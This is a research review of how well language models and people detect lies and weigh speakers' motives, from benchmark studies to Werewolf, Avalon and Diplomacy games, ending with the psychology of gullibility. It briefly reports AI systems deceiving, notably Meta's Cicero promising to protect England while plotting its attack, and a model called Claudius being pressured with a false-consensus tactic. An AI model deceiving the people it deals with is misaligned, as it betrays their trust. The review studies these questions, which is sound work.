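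Barkett and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's pattern reflects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy or its task. This seems doubtful, because the user hadn't written the reviews and offered no opinion of them. The reviews may also have been in the models' training data, since the dataset was published in 2011.

Warning models about deception doesn't always help. When the prompt mentioned possible deception, o3's accuracy rose from 67% to 74.5%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. Judging by its figures, Claude caught about four in five lies with the warning, up from about half, but also rejected about three in five honest reviews.

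False accusations matter more outside the laboratory, where most people are honest. If five of every hundred callers asking for a refund were lying, an AI agent that judged them as accurately as o3 judged the reviews would catch three of the five liars and turn away about 24 honest customers.

### Seven theories and little improvement

Other researchers have used interviews instead of hotel reviews, which are an odd test of social sense. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. It tended to believe people who talked about their friends and disbelieve students who denied cheating. Asking it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. Michigan State University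 (2025) reports over 19,000 AI participants, but all were the same model given different instructions.

The same pair gave models more substantial help in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026). The 700 statements came from five sources: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged every statement using each of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the models also received relevant passages from the academic literature on the theory.

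Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the passages didn't change it. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% depending on the theory, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32% to 88%. That share was lowest with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check while liars avoid them. It was highest with Levine's own truth-default theory, which holds that people believe one another unless something makes them suspicious, and that this usually works because most communication is honest.

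Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule to follow when they lacked good evidence, but didn't give them better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most inclined to believe the statements it judged. Every prompt described one of the theories, so the experiment doesn't show how these models judge when asked without one.

### Is the lie in the text at all?

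A model may fail to spot a lie because the wording doesn't reveal it. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies with software and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers, programs that sort statements into true and false. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted for equal numbers of true and false statements. Classifiers built on large language models did no better than much older methods. People who score statements by hand for features such as the amount of detail reach about 70%.

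Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75% under current research conventions. Their estimate depends on rather poor data. Only about an eighth of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and classifiers did worse when tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. Still, very different methods reach similar accuracy, and o3's best score on the hotel reviews is in the same range. If the ceiling is real, an agent that reads as well as anything yet built will still misjudge at least one statement in four when half of them are lies. Better reading won't fix this, so the agent needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an order record.

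However, models do miss some information they could have used. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the explanations that a model from Mistral gave for its verdicts. They mostly addressed whether the content was factually plausible and rarely whether the writer meant to deceive. When the model judged a lie to be truthful, it often cited the writer's honest tone, emotion or consistency, all of which a practised con artist can supply.

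Checking facts doesn't protect against someone who misleads by telling the truth. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A perfect lie detector would not flag this statement. A listener would become suspicious only by asking why the investigator chose to mention those patients. The experiments on true and false statements don't test this skill, but work on motives comes closer to testing it.

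### Advice from someone on commission

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what they call motivational vigilance, which means adjusting how much to believe a speaker based on the speaker's intentions and incentives.

The first experiment was a game of counting dots. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet made an estimate, then saw another player's number and could revise. The number was sometimes the other player's advice and sometimes their real answer, which the model had spied on. Both models moved further towards the spied answer, as people do, and relied more on the other player when the two shared their winnings. Reasoning step by step made the models move further towards both advice and spied answers. In three of the four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way, compared with 34 to 37% for people.

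The second experiment compared models with a rational listener from cognitive science. The rational listener assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's gain, *R*_L, against their own, *R*_S:

*R* = λ*R*_L + (1 − λ)*R*_S.

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker weights your payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ. Suppose someone recommends an investment that will either gain or lose you 10 points, and earns a 10-point commission if you buy. For a stranger with λ = 0.2, recommending a good investment is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and recommending a bad one is worth −2 + 8 = 6. He does better by recommending either one than by staying silent, so you learn little from his advice. For a close friend with λ = 0.8, the values are 8 + 2 = 10 and −8 + 2 = −6, so her recommendation is good evidence that the investment is sound. Without the commission,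 even the stranger's advice would be some evidence, because he would gain nothing by recommending a bad investment.

Wu and colleagues gave models 16 recommendations in each of three settings (finance, property and medicine), pairing four speakers of varying closeness with four sizes of payment. They asked the models how good each recommended option was and, separately, how trustworthy each speaker was and how much the payment mattered. They then checked whether each model rated the options as a rational listener with the same views about trust and payment would. The correlation with the rational listener's ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both models had a correlation of 0.94 with people's answers.

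Smaller models did much worse, and surprisingly, reasoning models did too. The correlation with the rational listener was about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. R1 did well when it was choosing for itself (0.79), but it ignored trust and payment when it was helping a user choose (−0.14), which is the position most agents are in.

This is good evidence that the better models treat a commission as a reason for doubt. But the vignettes state who is speaking and what they stand to gain. Each model also rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, with the payments changing from one question to the next, which made it hard to miss what was being tested.

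### Three hundred advertisements

Wu and colleagues therefore tested the models on real advertising. They removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, then asked three models about the product's quality, the channel's gain from the deal and the channel's trustworthiness. The correlation between the models' answers and the rational listener's fell to between −0.01 and 0.19, depending on the model and prompt.

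When the prompt also told the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, including its intentions and incentives, the correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight. The best result was still only 0.31. Models also followed the rational listener more closely on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that the rest of the sales talk distracts them.

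The sharp drop doesn't prove that the models fell for the advertisements. The score measures whether ratings rise and fall with trust and incentive, so a model that called every product mediocre would also score near zero. All the speakers were sponsored YouTubers, who differ from one another much less than a stranger differs from a close friend, and this alone would lower the correlation. Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the 300 advertisements, and people might have done badly too.

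### White lies

White lies, which people tell out of kindness, separately test whether models understand why people say false things. For *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 conversations in which someone tells a white lie, modelled on an older psychological test. In that test, Helen, who wanted a rabbit for Christmas, gets encyclopedias from her parents and tells them it's just what she wanted. The conversations run to about 33 turns, with characters who leave and miss part of the talk.

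People scored above 85% on every type of question, though only 12 took part and they answered only a sample of the questions. None of the nine models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, reached 50% when it had to recognise both that a statement was false and why the speaker had made it.

DeepSeek-V3 recognised a lie 79% of the time when the conversation stated a fact that contradicted it, but only 35% of the time when the truth never came up and the motive was the only clue. GPT-4o dropped less, from 79% to 61%. Like the Mistral model, both models relied heavily on contradictions between facts, which a caller with a careful story won't provide.

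The models also did much better when they could choose from a list of answers. DeepSeek picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time but gave it in its own words only 26% of the time. GPT-4o fell from 54% to 17%. DeepSeek-V3 marked the free answers, including its own. People answered the question about motive only from a list, so we don't know how well they would have done without one.

### Knowing and noticing

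The models tested in 2025 had much more trouble detecting motives than taking them into account. GPT-4o discounted a stranger's paid recommendation almost exactly as people do when it was explicitly shown the payment. Its judgement was much worse when it had to find the motive in a page of sales talk, and improved somewhat with a one-sentence hint about where to look. DeepSeek picked out a kind motive from a list far more often than it named one unaided.

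Even when reminded to consider incentives, GPT-4o and the other models scored far below their results on the vignettes, so failing to notice incentives can't be the whole problem. A model also has to judge from a transcript how much a particular YouTuber cares about the audience, and the transcript may not contain enough information to tell.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. The agents that Robinson and colleagues tested could tell harmful advice from helpful advice when asked to rate it, while the models that bought fake Christmas bargains rarely voiced suspicion unprompted. Both results fit the older pattern, but neither study was designed to separate a model's ability to spot deception when asked from its tendency to notice it unprompted.

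A restaurant could tell its agent that callers sometimes lie to get refunds. The experience with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests testing that instruction on honest callers first.

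## Do models catch liars in Werewolf, Avalon and Diplomacy?

Social deduction games are closer to a conversation with a con artist than most lie-detection tests, in which a model judges a finished text and can't question the writer. In these games, some players hide their role and the others have to identify them through talk and votes. A model can therefore challenge a suspect, watch what the suspect does next, and lose the game by trusting the wrong player.

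### The rules, and what guessing would achieve

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few players are secretly wolves and know who the other wolves are. Each night they kill a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to exile. The villagers win if they get rid of every wolf, and the wolves win once they make up half of the surviving players. Some villagers have special powers. The Seer, for example, learns one player's role each night.

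Avalon also sets an Evil minority, who know one another, against a Good majority, who don't know whom to trust. The players agree on teams to send on quests, and an Evil player on a team can secretly make its quest fail. Three successes win the game for Good and three failures win it for Evil. (The full game adds special roles.)

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War, and none has a hidden role. They negotiate in private and then all move at the same time, and no promise is binding.

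In Werewolf and Avalon, a player's role decides whether they have to lie or detect lies, so researchers can test the same model at both. But the two skills are hard to measure separately when copies of one model play each other. If the wolves usually win, they may be good liars or the villagers may be poor detectives. To find out which, researchers have to keep the model on one side the same and vary the model on the other.

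The results also need comparing with guesswork. Suppose eight players include two wolves, who kill a villager on the first night. Seven players remain, and a villager who accuses one of the other six at random is right one time in three. Now suppose the village exiles a random player every day and nobody has special powers. The first exile hits a wolf with probability 2/7, after which the village finds the second wolf with probability 7/15. If the first exile misses, the village's chance of winning falls to 2/15. Altogether it wins

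(2/7 × 7/15) + (5/7 × 2/15) ≈ 23%

of its games.

### Good liars and poor detectives

The early studies mostly found that models were better at lying than at detecting lies. In Hoodwinked, a 2023 game by Aidan O'Gara, one player is a killer and the others try to vote the killer out. More advanced models were better killers, apparently because they argued better in the discussions. AvalonBench, from the same year, had ChatGPT play the Good side against simple programs playing Evil. ChatGPT won 22% of its games, while a simple program playing Good won 38%.

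Based on such results, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *WOLF* that models' skill at deceiving grows faster than their skill at detecting deception. They point out that Werewolf Arena, an influential 2024 contest between models, recorded who won and who was eliminated but not which statements were lies. Their version of Werewolf has eight players, including a Seer and a Doctor, who can protect one player a night. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and the other players record whether they think it was.

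The wolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. With random exiles, the villagers would have won about 23 games, though the comparison is rough because WOLF requires a majority to exile a player.

According to the abstract, wolves deceived in 31% of their turns, and listeners had a precision of 71 to 73% and an accuracy of 52%. Precision here means the share of flagged statements that the speakers themselves had labelled deceptive. Speakers gave that label to 69% of all statements, so flagging statements at random would have given nearly the same precision. Even ordinary villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out.

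Across the 1,711 judgements in the published counts, listeners flagged 57% of the statements that speakers called deceptive and 44% of those they called honest. That gives a *d′* of about 0.3, compared with 1.0 for o3 on the hotel reviews. Someone who flagged every statement would have been right 72% of the time.

Average suspicion of wolves rose from about 52% in early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of ordinary villagers and the Doctor stayed at 44 to 46%. This suggests that models learn something about a liar from repeated contact. But in another of the paper's tables, villagers finished the game less suspicious of wolves (46%) than of their allies, the Seer (54%) and the Doctor (52%). Listeners also flagged fabrications less often (40%) than statements the speakers called truthful (51%). The Seer drew less suspicion after revealing what it knew, so the models may have suspected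 players partly for withholding information.

Some of WOLF's figures contradict each other. The abstract gives the number of statements as 7,320, but the results section gives 324. In the results section, wolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, which is far more than 31%. The labels also depend on how models judge their own honesty. WOLF is decent evidence that its players detected lies poorly, but its exact rates are not very reliable.

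### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared how well one model could identify AI and human liars in Mafia. They had GPT-4o play 35 games and collected transcripts of 28 games between people recruited online. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo both sets of transcripts, with the players' roles removed, and had it predict which two players in each game were the mafia.

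| GPT-4 Turbo named | Human games | GPT-4o games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member | 59% (chance 40%) | 52% (chance 38%) |
| Both | 13% (chance 3%) | 8% (chance 2%) |

Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive more effectively than people. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small differences, especially since each game counts several times, once for every day it lasted. On the fourth day, GPT-4o's mafia became easier to find than the human mafia, although only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games lasted that long. GPT-4o's messages also averaged 110 words, compared with six for people, and a typical GPT-4o game contained nearly 70 times as much text. The length of the text may have hindered the detector more than the quality of the lies did.

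Newer models' statements still contain slight clues that they are playing as wolves. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 150 games of a twelve-player Chinese version of Werewolf, played by 12 models. They compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, because a Seer sounds different for reasons unrelated to lying. After seeing two examples of each kind, five language models could tell whether a single statement came from a wolf or a villager 61 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

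The wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing doubt. Human raters, who didn't know the roles, found that wolves over-explained when defending themselves and made more of a show of being fair and reliable.

Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was false, and a wolf can say many true things. They also found that a simple text classifier could tell villagers from the special roles on their side with 90% accuracy. A program can evidently learn how players in a role talk without learning anything about lies, so a good score at spotting wolves is weaker evidence of lie detection than it seems.

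### A tournament of frontier models

The largest public test is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 31,500 games of eight-player Werewolf between leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's raw win rate depends partly on the role and teammates it happens to get, so the researchers estimated how much each model added to its side's chances of winning in each role.

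Gemini 3 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash came first and second. Both helped their side whether they played wolf, villager, Seer or Doctor. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. So in this tournament the best liars were also among the best detectives, which doesn't fit the older pattern very well. Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the two Gemini models noticed when a player's public claims didn't match their votes, and used these mismatches to win over their teammates.

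Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their side when they played the Seer. The Seer's power reveals a player's true role, so failing to spot liars probably wasn't the problem. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest these models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

The ratings are relative, so a model can rank first even if all the models are poor at catching liars, and no people took part. Google also ran the contest and its own models won, although it published poker results from the same platform in which GPT-5.2 won comfortably and Gemini 3 Pro lost money. Poker players hide their cards but don't talk, so skill at handling hidden information doesn't automatically carry over between games.

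### What the proposer gains

In Diplomacy, a player has to judge each promise by whether the other side has a reason to keep it. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first AI system to play the full game, including negotiations, at a human level. In 40 anonymous online games, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once.

Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. Its designers explained that a system that only imitated human players would be easy to manipulate, because it might make a concession if an opponent wrote as if the system had already agreed to it. The planner guarded against this by working out which moves would benefit each player, and therefore which promises each had reason to keep.

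Good planning seems to have mattered more than good conversation. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and reported in 2024 that it usually outplayed them but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. (It did sometimes deceive. Peter Park and colleagues describe a game in which it promised to protect England while plotting with Germany to attack.)

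In 2025 Wongkamjan's team used similar calculations to detect lies between human players. Their program extracts the proposed deal from the messages and estimates its value to each side. Suppose Austria asks Italy to move its army out of Venice so that they can attack Turkey together. If both keep to the plan, each gains a city. If Italy moves and Austria walks into Venice, Austria gains two cities and Italy loses one. Austria therefore gains more by breaking the deal, but only if Italy does as it is asked. When the program flagged a message, it was right much more often than a language model, which flagged many honest messages.

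This kind of vigilance requires a good estimate of what everyone stands to gain, which a player can make from the Diplomacy board, but no feel for tone or character. The refund agent could work out what its caller gains if it believes her, but a real manager would ask for the same payment. Knowing what she would gain is a reason for the agent to check her identity, but it isn't enough to show whether she is lying.

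### Training a model to find liars

If weak social reasoning makes models easy to fool, training them to reason about other minds should help. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *AVCORP*. They simulated 250 five-player games of a simplified Avalon, with two Evil players in each. Language models wrote most of the dialogue, following a list of 37 tactics that range from sharing evidence to half-truths and gaslighting. One tactic, "false consensus", means exaggerating how many people agree to pressure someone. The Anthropic employee who told Claudius that a whole division had voted for "Big Dawg" used this tactic.

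One Good player in each game is the Investigator. After every round, the Investigator writes a case for each other player being Good and a case for that player being Evil, and notes how suspicious the player seems and what the player believes. For strong suspects, it adds a second-order belief about what the suspect wants others to think. In one game, a two-player quest fails, and one of the two responds to an accusation by changing the subject. The Investigator infers that this player is counting on the confusion to delay his exposure.

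Part of the problem can be solved by logic alone. If the Investigator goes on a quest with one other player and it fails, the other player must be Evil. A player who used only the quest results and guessed among the remaining possible pairs would name both Evil players in about 32% of games. The Investigator's notes named both in 93%. That figure is somewhat inflated because language models wrote two versions of each set of notes, and when both were sound, a judge that knew the true roles chose between them.

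Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games. They tested it on the other 25 and on 20 games that people had played with the usual special roles. The table shows how often the model named both Evil players and nobody else, with the more successful of two training schemes.

| | Simulated games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked about beliefs | 24% | 40% |
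| Trained on beliefs (average of three runs) | 64% | 40% |
| Untrained, asked about beliefs and tactics | 48% | 20% |
| Trained on beliefs and tactics (one run) | 72% | 35% |
| Guessing two players | 17% | 10% |

The best version solved 18 of the 25 simulated games. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that without such training, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12. Current frontier models can therefore find scripted liars much more often than chance, at least in a game with quest results to reason from.

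Training helped much less with human liars than in simulated games. The trained versions gave better answers round by round, but the number of games with a correct final verdict rose only from four to seven with one prompt and did not rise with the other. Some of the large gain on simulated games may have come from learning the answer format. In those games, the untrained model often named only one suspect, which could never count as correct, whereas at the end of the human games it nearly always named two.

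We also can't tell from AVCORP whether the nested beliefs helped, because every trained version learned to write about beliefs and none learned only to name the culprits. And although the paper's subtitle refers to "resisting deception", the tests measure only detection. In the simulated games, every proposed team goes ahead however the Investigator votes, so its suspicions don't affect the outcome.

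In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) do make the model act on its suspicions. They trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first imitated turns by stronger models that had won, then learned only from its own wins and losses.

Training raised the model's win rate against Google's Gemma 3 27B from 33% to 81% on the three games it had practised. When it was on the side looking for a hidden player, the share of its votes that fell on one doubled from 41% to 82%. Its win rate on three new games with hidden roles rose from 39% to 54%, but when He and colleagues repeated the training, the second model finished at 38% on those games, no better than before training.

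The first model also improved against an opponent it had never met. It won 57% of games when it had to find the hidden player, up from 31% before training, and 38% when it had to stay hidden, up from 27%. The second gain came entirely from the imitation stage, so learning from wins and losses had made the model better at finding liars but no better at hiding from a new opponent. This is the opposite of what the WOLF hypothesis would suggest. But some of the improvement came from trained players sharing more information and coordinating their votes, which an agent alone on the phone with a caller can't do.

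### From the game to the phone call

A Werewolf player knows from the start that somebody is lying, and that expectation may offset a model's truth bias. A villager can also be suspicious without consequence until the vote. Most of the refund agent's callers are honest, so a restaurant whose agent was equally suspicious would soon lose customers.

Players also know from the rules what a liar wants. A wolf wants to survive the vote and an Evil player wants quests to fail, so other players can ask whether a remark serves that aim. The agent has to work out for itself what a caller might want, as models had to with the YouTube advertisements.

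Games also give players evidence that a liar can't explain away, such as failed quests and voting records. A model that uses this evidence well would probably also use a restaurant's order records well, but the skill is of little help to an agent that has no records.

Most of the liars in these studies were also language models, often told how to lie. The AVCORP results suggest that practice on such liars only partly prepares a model for human ones. Saad et al. haven't tested their detector outside Avalon. He et al. ranked their models on 17 social games and found that the improvement came mainly from hidden-role games, with no significant change in bluffing games.

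Finally, these games, like the theory-of-mind tests, don't show whether a model becomes suspicious unprompted, because a villager has to vote every day and AVCORP's Investigator has to rate every player after every round. A better test of this would put a liar in only one game in twenty, without warning the players, and deduct points for accusing an honest player.

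## Does social understanding protect people from being conned?

Psychologists have found a fairly weak link between how well people understand others and how hard they are to fool. They have looked for it in children, in adults with developmental conditions and in the general population. The belief that poor social understanding makes an agent easy to con comes from experience with people. Small children are gullible, and families worry about relatives who find strangers hard to read.

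### Children and tricksters

Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011), in *The Development of Distrust*, showed 90 children aged three to five a series of informants who gave advice about where to find a hidden sticker. Helpers were happy to give correct advice, and "trickers" were happy to give wrong advice. Three-year-olds tended to accept advice from both.

Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, separated the abilities involved in detecting deception. Three-year-olds already preferred the word of a kind speaker to that of a nasty one, but children did not understand until four that what a known liar told them was false. At about four, they also began to recognise lies from someone who meant to deceive them, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years.

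Children also begin to pass the Sally-Anne task at about four, so they may become wary because they have grasped that people can hold false beliefs and realise that somebody might want to give them one. Sperber and colleagues doubt this because, in versions of the task that require no talking, children seem to expect people to act on false beliefs by their second year, long before they become wary. Sperber and colleagues suggest that wariness and passing the standard task may both come from a growth in executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a first response. Or children may pay more attention to false beliefs because they have started to worry about deception.

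Some evidence suggests that executive function helps protect people from being deceived. In one experiment, 88 three- and four-year-olds played a game whose rules rewarded a partner either for cooperating with them or for tricking them. Children with better executive function were better at judging when to believe the partner, but theory-of-mind scores were unrelated to how well children used the rules.

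Young children also seem to have a particular weakness for speech. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds either heard an adult say that a sticker was in the wrong place or saw her put an arrow there. Both groups went to the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, while those who heard the false claim kept believing it. A child who simply couldn't understand deception should have done equally badly in both cases. *Epistemology for Beginners* offers a possible reason, which is that young children can treat a statement as false but are too trusting to do so. (The arrow result has another explanation, since the children may have gone on trusting the adult and decided that her arrow meant something else.)

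### Autism

Autistic adults often have difficulty with theory-of-mind tests, so one would expect them to be easier to deceive. Williams, Nicholson and colleagues (2018), in *Can you spot a liar?*, showed 27 autistic adults and 27 others of similar age and IQ videos of students denying that they had cheated in an experiment. Half of the students had cheated. Some were easy to read, such as one who answered "no" when the interviewer asked if he was telling the truth, then hurriedly corrected himself. The autistic group averaged 0.46 on these students and the comparison group averaged 0.72, where zero means guessing. This difference is large, at 0.86 standard deviations. Neither group did better than guessing on students who were hard to read.

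The researchers had already shown the videos to 216 university students, who also took two theory-of-mind tests. In one they chose a word for the thought or feeling in a photograph of someone's eyes, and in the other they described what two animated triangles were doing. Scores on these tests had almost no correlation with how well the students spotted lies (*r* = 0.04). Students who reported more autistic traits did somewhat worse on the videos (*r* = −0.18), and this hardly changed when the researchers controlled for theory of mind. Williams and colleagues suggest that people learn the signs of lying by spending time with others, and that people with more autistic traits get less practice.

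*The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deception and autism, offers a good reply to this. Before people consider whether a speaker is lying, they have to suspect that the speaker might want to plant a false belief, which requires theory of mind. The experiment couldn't test that step, because the researchers asked for a verdict on every video. The students' theory-of-mind scores were also in the normal range, and the autistic adults never took those tests. So theory of mind might still matter a great deal for people who have very little of it, or when nobody has mentioned lying.

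Dando, Buchanan and Maras (2026), in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, had 394 adults each watch one interview with a woman who was either honest or lying about a quarrel she had witnessed. Autistic participants recognised 26% of the lies and non-autistic participants 45.5%, although both groups recognised about 70% of the truths. The honest women gave about twice as much detail as the liars, so there was a cue to notice. The autistic group scored much lower on questions about social situations, but also on questions about physical ones, so the groups didn't differ only in understanding minds. Dando and colleagues didn't check whether each person's score predicted their verdict. The autistic participants reported their own diagnoses, and the study used only two lying interviewees.

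### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that makes people talkative and unusually friendly, even to strangers. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* describes it as high social motivation combined with weak social cognition. People with it are more willing than others their age to approach untrustworthy faces, according to *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques*.

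This fits the idea that poor social understanding makes people vulnerable, but there are two other explanations. One is low IQ. People with Williams syndrome have an average IQ of about 55, according to *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome*, so comparing them with people of the same age doesn't isolate social understanding. The other is their friendliness, which may be enough to put them at risk. *Heterogeneity of Autism Characteristics in Genetic Syndromes* links their vulnerability to treating strangers much as they treat people they know. Someone who badly wants to get on with everybody could sense that a stranger is dangerous and go along with him anyway.

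### Ordinary people are poor lie detectors

Socially normal adults are not good at spotting lies, which suggests that social understanding is not a strong defence against being conned. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people without training or special equipment judged whether strangers were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

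People's average sensitivity, *d′*, was 0.24, close to that of the models playing Werewolf in WOLF and well below that of OpenAI's o3 on hotel reviews. The materials differ too much to prove that o3 is better than people at detecting deception, but the comparison undermines the assumption that ordinary people have a reliable sense for lies that AI lacks.

People also differ little in how well they detect lies. Psychologist Charles Bond told Science News, for *Lie defectives*, that "deception judgments depend more on the liar than the judge". In the analysis he described, people believed liars who seemed credible more often than honest speakers who didn't. The judge's skills, including theory of mind, can therefore make little difference.

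People may fail to catch liars because they look for the wrong signs, or because good signs hardly exist. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested these explanations against each other. Williams and colleagues cite it as support for the second, that even well-known signs of lying are too weak to be much use. Bond and DePaulo add that people expect a liar to look tormented. This expectation hurts honest people who are nervous because they badly need to be believed, and it helps a practised con artist who isn't nervous.

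Seeing the speaker didn't help much either. People who watched silent video did worse than people who read a transcript, and people who both saw and heard the speaker did not do significantly better than readers. A text-only agent may therefore lose less than one might think by not seeing or hearing someone.

### Believing by default

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains this poor performance as a downside of people's sensible habit of believing others by default. As Levine explains in IAI's *When to believe lies*, people don't consciously consider whether someone is honest until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, odd behaviour, a statement they know is false, or a warning from someone else.

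Believing by default works well when lies are rare. Suppose again that five of every hundred callers asking for a refund are lying. A clerk who believes everyone is right 95 times. A clerk who judges as accurately as the people in Bond and DePaulo's review catches two or three of the liars, turns away about 37 honest customers, and is right only about 61 times. (Of course, a restaurant may care more about one large fraudulent refund than about several annoyed customers.)

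On this theory, a clerk who understands other minds very well is still easy to con if nothing prompts her to use that understanding. Theory of mind might help her see a motive sooner, which is one kind of trigger, but a colleague's warning could also prompt her.

Sperber and colleagues had already objected to the idea of default trust in 2010, when its best-known defender was the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In one of his experiments, people read made-up facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. Gilbert predicted that distracting them at that point would make them remember false statements as true, and it did. He concluded that people accept what they hear automatically and reject it only afterwards, if at all.

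But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Uri Hasson and colleagues repeated the test in 2005 with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise when to be suspicious without already being vigilant. They propose that listeners interpret a message and judge whether to trust it at the same time, though the judging usually runs at a low level.

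In both views, people can trust each other most of the time and become suspicious when something is wrong. The views differ on whether people monitor for deception at all before that happens. Low-level monitoring would explain how people notice the triggers for suspicion, but the lie-detection results suggest that it misses a great many lies when the only evidence is what a stranger says and how they say it.

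### Knowledge, and how gullible people really are

In most lie-detection experiments, the judge knows nothing about the topic except what the speaker says, but outside the laboratory people usually know more. Sperber and colleagues argue that understanding a sentence brings related knowledge to mind, and that this gives listeners an easy way to check whether the sentence is true. For example, suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you can tell, without working out what Lucy wants, that either she is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor.

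Mercier relies heavily on checks like this in arguing that people aren't strongly gullible. His book *Not Born Yesterday* adds evidence from history and politics, and the Social Science Research Council summarises it as claiming that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail. In a review of the book, Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, in which the people who trusted others most were also the best at telling whom to trust. Harkness argues that we learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting people and sometimes finding out that we were wrong, so people who trust no one never learn who would have deserved their trust.

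Mercier's examples include advertising, where a small discount or a good shelf position may sway shoppers between nearly identical products. The shoppers lose little by this, so it hardly counts as gullibility. *Book Review*, by Traditions of Conflict, accepts the point but replies that anyone who responds to small cues gives others an opportunity to manipulate them. A con artist also has advantages over an advertiser, because he can choose his target, adjust the story as he goes, and keep to subjects the target knows nothing about.

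People can be poor at telling when someone is lying and still reject most harmful falsehoods, as long as they know enough about the subject. The low laboratory scores therefore contradict Mercier less than they seem to.

### Time to think and someone to ask

When people catch lies, they seldom seem to do so on the spot. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to describe a time when they had discovered that someone had lied to them. The students had most often relied on information from other people or physical evidence, and discovery had often taken days or longer. The study could not include lies that the students never discovered.

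A stranger in a hurry takes away both kinds of help. The man who phoned restaurants pretending to be a police officer spoke to managers, who judge staff and customers all day at work. A call to the local police station would have exposed him, but he kept them on the phone. Knowledge doesn't always protect people from this sort of pressure. In a 2006 study for the NASD Investor Education Foundation in the US, victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than people who hadn't fallen for it. This suggests that many victims are capable people, though financial knowledge isn't a measure of social skill.

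Reputation protects people even when nobody is checking for lies. Sperber and colleagues point out that repeatedly misleading the same people can damage a liar's reputation and do the liar more harm than good. Children as young as three use reputation, preferring informants whom others have described as kind. This protection works only if people remember who cheated them and tell others, which is why con artists prefer strangers and move on quickly.

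### From people to machines

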